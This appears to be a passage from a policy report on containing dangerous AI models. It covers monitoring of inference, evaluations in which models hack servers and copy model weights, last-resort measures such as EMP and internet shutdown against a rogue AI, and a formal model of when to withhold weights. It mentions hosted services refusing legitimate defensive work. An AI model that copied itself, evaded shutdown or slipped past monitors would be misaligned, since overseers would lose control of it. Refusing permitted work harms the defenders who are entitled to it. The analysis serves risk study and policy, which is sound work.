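Authorities might still be able to stop a limited group that has the weights from passing them on. But if thousands of people have downloaded them and the model fits on an unmonitored cluster, Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running it. Even the time before the weights are first posted publicly is less useful for containment than it would be after an ordinary leak, because a government that suspected there were ten hidden copies would have to keep looking for them indefinitely. Barnett rates both developing and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse.

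Because containment would mean monitoring even small clusters, Barnett concludes that it would be far less costly never to train such a model.

Barnett also thinks governments may not notice when they lose the chance to prevent it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. Nor does anyone know how to measure whether a model could start a chain of AI research leading to a catastrophically dangerous one. He recommends acting early instead of waiting for a clearer signal. The steps he proposes for now are much milder than a halt. Governments would locate existing AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, pay for research on monitoring, make developers report what their models can do, and start building trust between the United States and China.

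### How authorities could monitor inference

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes two ways to control what people do with a dangerous model. (Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligent AI.) In one, classifiers check the requests and answers on every monitored chip for forbidden work. Many AI companies already screen their own services this way. But users can disguise what they are doing, and inference needs so few chips that Scher thinks the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. If there were ten million suitable chips, a hypothetical figure, monitoring 99% of them would leave 100,000 unmonitored, enough to run about 6,000 copies of Kimi K3 at sixteen chips each.

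The other way is to build chips that run only approved models. A list of forbidden models would be less restrictive, but the chips would have to recognise altered copies, which current tests often fail to do. Scher thinks the difficulty of measuring what a model can do is a reason to use a list of permitted models instead. Each chip would have to prove which model it was running. The closest precedent is digital rights management, which publishers use to stop people from copying films and music. Scher notes that it has a poor track record.

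Neither method works on a chip that the authorities haven't found. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find them.

Much of the technology also doesn't exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates data-centre inspections as technically ready. It gives its lowest rating, meaning that no working prototype exists, to monitoring built into chips and to models that run only on particular hardware. A government that hoped to contain a dangerous model in these ways would have to start work years before the model appeared.

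### Models that copy themselves

Deterring people from copying a file would not stop a model that copies itself. Barnett thinks future models may be able to obtain computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Researchers call this autonomous replication and adaptation. A model with these abilities might spread widely without being able to do much harm. Barnett thinks one that was also catastrophically dangerous could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down.

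The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for some of the skills a model would need to replicate itself. Its test suite, RepliBench, covers whether a model can obtain money and computing power, get weights out of a secured system, install them elsewhere, and keep them running there for a long time. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate on its self-replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

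AISI tests the tasks separately, in a sealed environment, and uses simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors where it can, so the 60% figure is not a model's chance of escaping. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time, if the stages were independent. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's judgement that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". AISI had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

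A newer experiment combined several stages. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told three generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
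| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its rate over all runs was 15%. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A small Qwen model that runs on a single GPU copied itself in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, and some Qwen copies then repeated the process on another server.

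Air and colleagues made the task much easier than a real attack. Each server had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the instructions named the target. Each server also needed GPUs with enough memory for the model, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding and breaking into such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The weakness of the targets became less reassuring in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. But hardware still limits where a large model can go. The biggest model that copied itself takes up about 119 GB, and Kimi K3 is 13 times that size.

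Other reviewers have been cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, concluded that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and that agents still lost track of long tasks. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) called the evidence on replication speculative and conflicting. It weighed two studies from 2025, including the original RepliBench paper, but not the experiment by Air and colleagues. Its main objection still applies to that experiment, because nobody has shown a model sustaining itself without help while finding resources and avoiding detection.

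The lack of spontaneous attempts is only partly reassuring, because a person could order a model to spread. Air and colleagues think criminals and states both have reasons to give such an order. They also think spreading this way would be easier than an escape by a frontier model, which would first have to get its own weights out of the developer's systems.

### Last-resort measures

In September 2026, Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that AI companies were building emergency brakes, but researchers did not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A brake in the developer's data centre might not affect a copy running somewhere else. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do if a hostile AI had already spread around the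 world or was about to. He chose three measures that might have a global effect and that the country could conceivably carry out quickly and alone.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken it about tenfold, and large data centres may be better shielded than most buildings. A strong pulse would also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

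Nobody can find out how much damage the pulses would do to computers without setting one off. The pulses could badly damage power grids, which would hurt both the AI and the people trying to fight it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. If the authorities knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut the power there instead. Vermeer thinks the pulse may not be a viable option.

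The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers several ways to do it. One relies on the announcements that networks constantly exchange about which addresses they can reach. If the largest operators all withdrew these announcements, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the American government would need to control almost all of those operators at once, and many are abroad.

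It would have an easier time with the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since names are mainly for people's convenience.

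Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough. There are over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some. Any long shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety and many other services. Existing copies of the model would keep running on their servers, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet.

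The remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. One kind would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the hostile AI needs. Another would search for copies of the AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, partly because governments could give them whole data centres, while the hostile AI would have to steal its computing power. But nobody has built them, and a program independent enough to defeat the hostile AI might also escape human control.

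Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable and that preventing such a crisis is therefore imperative. He also wants governments to plan a joint response in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants acted as senior American officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Vermeer's results support Barnett's argument about an AI that has already spread worldwide. They provide little evidence about one still confined to a few places, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres.

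### Severity

Nobody has shown that any current model can cause the kind of catastrophe that worries Barnett. It is harder to be sure whether current models meet his wider definition, which includes models that could help to build a dangerous successor. Scher notes that nobody can currently put an upper limit on what a model can do, so a developer couldn't prove that its model falls outside the definition. A cautious government might therefore forbid a lot of harmless training.

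Barnett's conclusion also depends on adaptation failing. If a model's main danger is that it finds software flaws, some uncontrolled copies may be tolerable once defenders have patched their systems. Helen Toner recommends adaptation for such dangers, but she makes an exception for loss of control. She and Barnett therefore disagree mostly about models that are dangerous because people would misuse them.

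### The political cost of limiting training

Barnett expects strong opposition to limits on training. People and businesses will depend on AI and want it to improve, AI companies will lobby against restrictions, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But he doubts today's leaders would do the same for AI unless they came to believe the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

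The monitoring could also do harm. Scher warns that governments could use some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* acknowledges that its measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argues that controlling a dangerous model after its release would be much more invasive. That is probably true, but it is a reason to limit training only if someone would otherwise build such a model. If nobody would, the limits would have major drawbacks and no benefit.

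Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want the United States to become more resilient to advanced AI, however it develops, without restricting the pace of progress. Their approach would probably meet less opposition and would be useful even if a catastrophically dangerous model never appeared. But it might not help much against the kind of AI that Vermeer describes.

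### Development elsewhere

A limit in one country would leave developers in other countries free to train the same model. Barnett accepts this and wants an international agreement built around the United States and China. Even a worldwide limit would weaken with time, because training the same model takes fewer GPUs each year. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a threefold reduction each year, a run that takes 10,000 GPUs today could be done in the same time on eight GPUs after about six and a half years. Training would then be no easier to detect than inference.

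That is why Scher's plan also restricts research, which may be the hardest part to enforce. He cites an estimate that developers needed less than eight H100 chips' worth of computing to come up with about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, and testing them properly takes more chips. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law. If progress also slowed to a tenth of its former pace, the six and a half years would become 65. But a model that could do AI research by itself might replace the people who had stopped.

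### Containing large models for a time

Containment might work for longer than Barnett suggests if the dangerous model is very large. Few people own the sixteen or so H200 chips needed to run Kimi K3, and authorities could watch the cloud companies and large data centres that hold most such chips. They would still miss some chips. The smuggling network that the US Justice Department described in 2025 handled perhaps 5,000, enough to run about 300 copies of K3 if they were as good as H200s.

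Whether 300 copies are too many depends on how the model causes harm. Barnett concedes that a model that is dangerous only when it uses a great deal of computing may have to run on large clusters, which authorities would already be monitoring under his plan. One example could be a model that needs thousands of copies working together to speed up AI research. Controls on large clusters might contain that model for some years, until smaller models could do the same work. They would not contain a model that could help someone make a biological weapon while running on one hidden server.

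## A calculation of when withholding stops paying

Withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get the same capability. They may include foreign intelligence services, but also hospitals and volunteer programmers who wanted the model for defence. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that restrictions may at best delay determined hackers, and at worst put defenders at a disadvantage. The catastrophically dangerous models that Barnett describes would justify a long delay, no matter who else it slowed. For less dangerous models that are useful to both attackers and defenders, Commey offers a formal way to work out whom withholding delays and when it stops being worthwhile.

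### Three groups and four policies

The calculation starts with a developer that has already trained such a model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute if they can't get the model. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic misusers would use the model only if it were easy to get. Defenders are the many companies, hospitals and software maintainers that could use the model to protect themselves and others.

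The developer chooses among four policies:

- Controlled access, in which people use the model through a service that can monitor them and cut them off.
- A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights, which the developer publishes at once with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights, which the developer publishes at once with few safeguards.

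While the developer controls access, adversaries and defenders find substitutes at random times. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding one in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has been looking. Sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of $\lambda_S$ per year and defenders at a rate of $\lambda_D$, so their average waits are $1/\lambda_S$ and $1/\lambda_D$ years. Commey's baseline sets $\lambda_S$ at 0.95 and $\lambda_D$ at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. These numbers, like all the inputs to the calculation, are illustrative assumptions. Defenders wait longer on average, but because both waits are random, they would still get a substitute first about 42% of the time.

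If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates of those routes add up. Suppose theft and leaks made up 0.30 of the adversaries' 0.95, and distillation and competing models made up the other 0.65. A developer with perfect security would then lengthen the adversaries' average wait from about 13 months to 18. That delay may be worth having, but most of the original rate would remain.

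A substitute also has to be good enough for a particular task. A model that finds software flaws may be no substitute for one that can carry out a whole intrusion, so a group's rate can be high for one capability and low for another.

### Whom restriction delays more

Commey adds up the time each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. The discount rate $\rho$ sets how much less. At the baseline value of 0.35, a year's delay reduces the weight to about 70%. A group that had the capability from the start would have a total of $1/\rho$. A group that has to find a substitute gets only a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\rho)$ of that. Under restriction, the gap between the adversaries' total, $A_S$, and the defenders' total, $A_D$, simplifies to

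$$A_S - A_D = \frac{\lambda_S-\lambda_D}{(\lambda_S+\rho)(\lambda_D+\rho)}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so adversaries have a net advantage exactly when $\lambda_S$ is greater than $\lambda_D$. With the baseline numbers, restriction reduces adversaries' access to 73% of what immediate release would have given them, and defenders' access to 67%.

That alone does not justify publishing the weights, because removing 27% of adversaries' access may prevent more harm than restoring the 33% that defenders lack. Restriction also keeps the model from nearly all opportunistic misusers, who have hardly any other way to get it.

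An official may care more about a particular date than about a discounted total. Publication makes a difference to a group only if the group still has no substitute, and the chance of that after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. With the baseline rates, the chance after one year is 39% for sophisticated adversaries, 50% for defenders, and close to 100% for opportunistic misusers.

Other numbers can reverse the comparison between adversaries and defenders. In one of Commey's examples, $\lambda_S$ is 0.2 and $\lambda_D$ is 1.5, so most defenders find a substitute within a year and most adversaries don't. Publication adds 3.7 times as much expected capability to the adversaries as to the defenders. In another example, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to them, so publication still adds slightly more to the adversaries (0.68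 against 0.61). Help with a biological weapon might fit this second example, since a hospital can't do much with the same information.

### When release overtakes control

Commey derives an exact threshold for a simplified, linear case. Each unit of capability in adversaries' hands does $\alpha$ units of harm a year, and each unit in defenders' hands prevents $\beta$. The model gives adversaries $q_S$ units. Let $\Psi(\lambda_S)$ be the welfare from publishing the weights minus the welfare from controlling access. Then

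$$\Psi(\lambda_S) = \Psi(0) + \frac{\alpha q_S}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda_S+\rho}.$$

$\Psi(0)$ is the comparison if adversaries could never find a substitute, and it is negative whenever control would then be better. The quantity $\alpha q_S/\rho$ is the discounted harm that adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. As $\lambda_S$ rises, they do more of this harm even under control, so control prevents less of it.

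Commey defines $\theta$ as control's initial advantage divided by that harm:

$$\theta = -\frac{\rho\,\Psi(0)}{\alpha q_S}, \qquad \lambda_S^* = \frac{\rho\,\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

Release is better than control when $\lambda_S$ is above $\lambda_S^*$. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the threshold equals the discount rate. At a discount rate of 0.35, this means adversaries take just under three years on average to find a substitute. If $\theta$ is 0.9, control remains better unless they find one within about four months on average. The threshold exists only when $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\theta$ is 1 or more, control is better however fast adversaries are, and if it is 0 or less, release is always better.

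Commey doesn't calculate $\theta$ for the baseline, but it is easy to calculate if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. For safeguarded open weights, $\theta$ is about 0.53 and the threshold is about 0.39. Release would therefore beat control if adversaries found a substitute in less than about two and a half years on average. Doubling the harm from opportunistic misuse raises the threshold to about 0.89, which shortens that average wait to 13 or 14 months. So the number of people who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get can matter as much as how quickly a foreign intelligence service finds a substitute.

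The baseline also includes a one-time loss of 0.38 for publishing weights that nobody can take back. If this loss were about five times as large, $\theta$ would reach 1 and the threshold would disappear. A belief like Barnett's would enter the calculation through this number. Someone who thinks the risk from publication is negligible will put in a small loss, while someone who thinks it risks an irreversible catastrophe will put in one so large that no value of $\lambda_S$ favours release. Commey takes the number as given, so the calculation can't settle that disagreement.

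The discount rate makes this number especially important. At 35% a year, harm ten years from now counts for 3% of its full weight. That may be reasonable for a model that will soon be obsolete, but copies don't wear out, so anyone worried about long-term misuse has to count nearly all of that harm in the one-time loss. If a stolen copy could cause the same catastrophe, part of the loss should also be counted under control. Commey's baseline sets the loss from control at zero, although other versions of the calculation vary it.

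### Whether defenders are ready in time

A defender-first window helps only if defenders put some protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives selected defenders a deployment rate of $\mu$, so they need $1/\mu$ years on average. For a window of $\tau$ years, the probability that they deploy in time is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

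The fraction in front is the chance that defenders finish first if there is no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. Three examples with a one-year window show how much the result depends on the rates.

| $\mu$ | Average time to deploy | $\lambda_S$ | Average time to a substitute | Chance of deploying in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
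| 2.5 | 5 months | 0.95 | 13 months | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | 5 months | 2.2 | 5.5 months | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 4 | 3 months | 0.11 |

Extending these windows would achieve very little. Even if they never closed, the chances would be 0.72, 0.53 and 0.11. Deploying twice as fast in the middle example would raise the chance from 0.53 to 0.69. Once a window is several months long, money for testing and installing patches may do more good than extra secrecy.

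The middle example uses 5.5 months, the midpoint of the 4 to 7 month lag that AISI measured between closed and open-weight models in cybersecurity. The newer figure in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* would put $\lambda_S$ at 1.7 to 2. But $\lambda_S$ depends on what a particular kind of adversary can get by any route, so it can differ from the rate implied by a release lag. A state that steals the weights in the first week doesn't have to wait for an open model. A criminal group may need months after an open release to find the hardware and learn to use it.

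The defenders' chance of being ready in time depends on how much the substitute's arrival time varies, as well as on its average. At a constant rate of 2.2 per year, adversaries have about a one in six chance of finding a substitute in the first month. If the substitute were certain to arrive after exactly five and a half months, the same average wait, defenders with the same deployment rate would be ready in time with probability 0.68 instead of 0.53.

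An open release also reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day, but Commey treats their waits for a substitute as independent. If most substitutes came from open releases, the two groups would wait about equally long, and restriction would give adversaries little advantage. Their advantage would have to come from routes that defenders can't or won't use, such as theft.

The evidence on $\mu$ is no better. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw would make $\mu$ about 26, but that average covers only patched flaws. In May, Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had disclosed.

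At least 60% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May still had no known patch on 2 November. If flaws were patched at a constant rate $\mu$, that rate was at most about 1.1 a year. With $\lambda_S$ at 2.2 and a one-year window, the chance of deploying in time is 92% if $\mu$ is 26 and 32% if $\mu$ is 1.1.

The lower rate may be too pessimistic, because some reports need no patch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities. However, the same article reports that Garrity's count of fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger had risen by only 15 since September, to 217. Companies such as Mozilla were much faster than volunteers, so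 $\mu$ varies between groups of defenders, as $\lambda$ does.

### A stronger case for the window

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reach a more favourable conclusion about giving defenders a head start. They model a week-by-week contest between attackers and defenders over software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. A better AI model raises the chance that each step succeeds in a given week.

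If both sides get each new model at the same time, the defender gains almost nothing. As their shared model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Both sides work faster, but users don't install patches any faster, so an attacker who is ready earlier has more weeks to do damage. If the defender gets Mythos Preview first, the best head start is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate release. For each new model, some early access for defenders is the best policy in 80% to 95% of the versions of the calculation that were tried.

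The 168-day length is much less certain. It falls by half if the contest is over one flaw instead of two. Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of delay themselves and took the success rates from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1.

They also assume that the attacker keeps using the previous model until the window closes, which means $\lambda_S$ is zero in Commey's terms. At Commey's baseline rate, adversaries would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days, and at a rate of 2.2 the chance would be 64%. The defender's advantage would therefore often end early. Regardless of the exact length of the window, writing and testing patches had the most influence on how the defender fared, which also suggests spending more on repairs.

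Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers how both sides might react to a window of early access. In the paper, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for flaws, and the bank may have to pay for some of the harm from a breach. Liability gives the bank a reason to use its early access well. But an attacker who expects repairs will hurry, so the bank may spend more on extra defence than it saves. Commey leaves out this reaction, because $\lambda_S$ stays the same whatever defenders do.

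### The simulation

Commey compares all four policies using a version of the calculation in which large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate harm. With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best at −1.067, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The units have no everyday meaning. Commey warns against taking 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

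Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and recorded which policy came out best in each. A second set of 2,048 used wider limits for every input.

| Policy | Share of wins, main limits | Share of wins, wider limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

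With narrower limits, controlled access won only 7.7% of the time and minimally restricted weights 0.5%. Safeguarded open weights won most often in every version, but with the wider limits they were barely ahead of controlled access. These shares count combinations that Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right, and someone who chose other combinations could get a very different ranking. Some wins were also nearly ties. Of the defender-first window's 642 wins with the main limits, 118 were by less than 0.01.

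The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access won 25.3% of the time in the quarter of cases where adversaries were slowest to find substitutes, and 12.9% in the quarter where they were fastest. Opportunistic misuse made a bigger difference, with controlled access winning 2.5% of the time when such misuse was lowest and 38.2% when it was highest. The other benefits of publication, such as privacy and competition, also mattered more than the adversaries' speed, so knowing that speed, $\lambda_S$, exactly would not be enough to choose a policy.

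The large difference between the two kinds of immediate release comes from opportunistic misusers. Commey assumes that safeguards don't affect sophisticated adversaries, who remove them. In the baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model only 13% less useful to defenders. Publishing with few safeguards is better only when there is little opportunistic misuse to deter, or when safeguards reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by much more than 13%.

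### When an adversary already has a substitute

Once a foreign intelligence service has stolen the weights or trained an equivalent model, withholding the original no longer affects what that service can do. In Commey's comparison of the remaining costs and benefits, safeguarded release is better if the yearly gain from better defence and other uses, minus the added opportunistic misuse, exceeds $\rho$ times the one-time loss from publication. With the baseline values, the net gain would have to exceed about 0.13 a year.

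The decision to stop withholding should therefore depend on the actor. Further secrecy about that model achieves nothing against the intelligence service, and effort is better spent on patching the systems the service might attack. Secrecy may gain some months against criminals who are still looking for a substitute, and it may prevent almost all the harm that opportunistic misusers would do with the model. A government that withheld the model only to keep it from that one state no longer has a reason to do so, but someone who wants to keep virology skills away from the public still does.

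Publishing the weights gives all these groups the same access. A developer could instead give many more defenders access through a hosted service, or give a vetted hospital network a private copy. In the baseline, controlled access reaches only 18% as many defenders as publication does, and a defender-first window reaches 48%. If a developer could reach half as many defenders as publication would, it would get part of the defensive benefit without giving the weights to every opportunist.

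Developers may not choose the policy that is best for everyone else. Commey points out that a company selling access to a model profits from controlling it, whether or not delaying release improves security. Another company might publish too readily because wide use of its model helps its business, even though other people suffer from the misuse. A developer's preference is therefore weak evidence about which policy is better.

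### What the calculation leaves out

Commey's calculation has no term for containing weights after they are published, whether by taking down copies, prosecuting people who hold them or requiring cloud companies to refuse to run them. In the calculation, everyone therefore has the weights permanently once they are public.

A rough way to model containment is to assume that it reduces opportunistic misuse after publication. In the linear example with a threshold of 0.39, halving that misuse would lower the threshold to about 0.25. Good containment would make it sensible to stop withholding weights earlier, because publishing them would do less damage. This sketch assumes that containment has no downsides, but limits on cloud hosting would also keep some defenders from using the weights.

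Using the baseline inputs, Commey varied the delay between publication and effective use from zero to nine months for both groups. Immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only when defenders could use the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries. Defenders might not be faster with a model as large as Kimi K3, because a state agency is more likely than a small hospital to have the hardware ready.

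Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would need and that nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different defenders take to get a substitute they can legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How long defenders take to turn access into tested protection that is actually in place.
4. How many attackers could act only because the weights were public, and how much harm they would do.
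5. How much additional protection a larger group of defenders would produce, and whether capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into protection.
6. How often hosted services refuse legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

Developers could already measure some inputs to this calculation by counting refusals and asking their partners when each fix went into use. The adversaries' waiting time is much harder to measure, because a state that has stolen a model has strong reasons to hide the theft. Officials might still estimate a wait of months when the state already has the weights.
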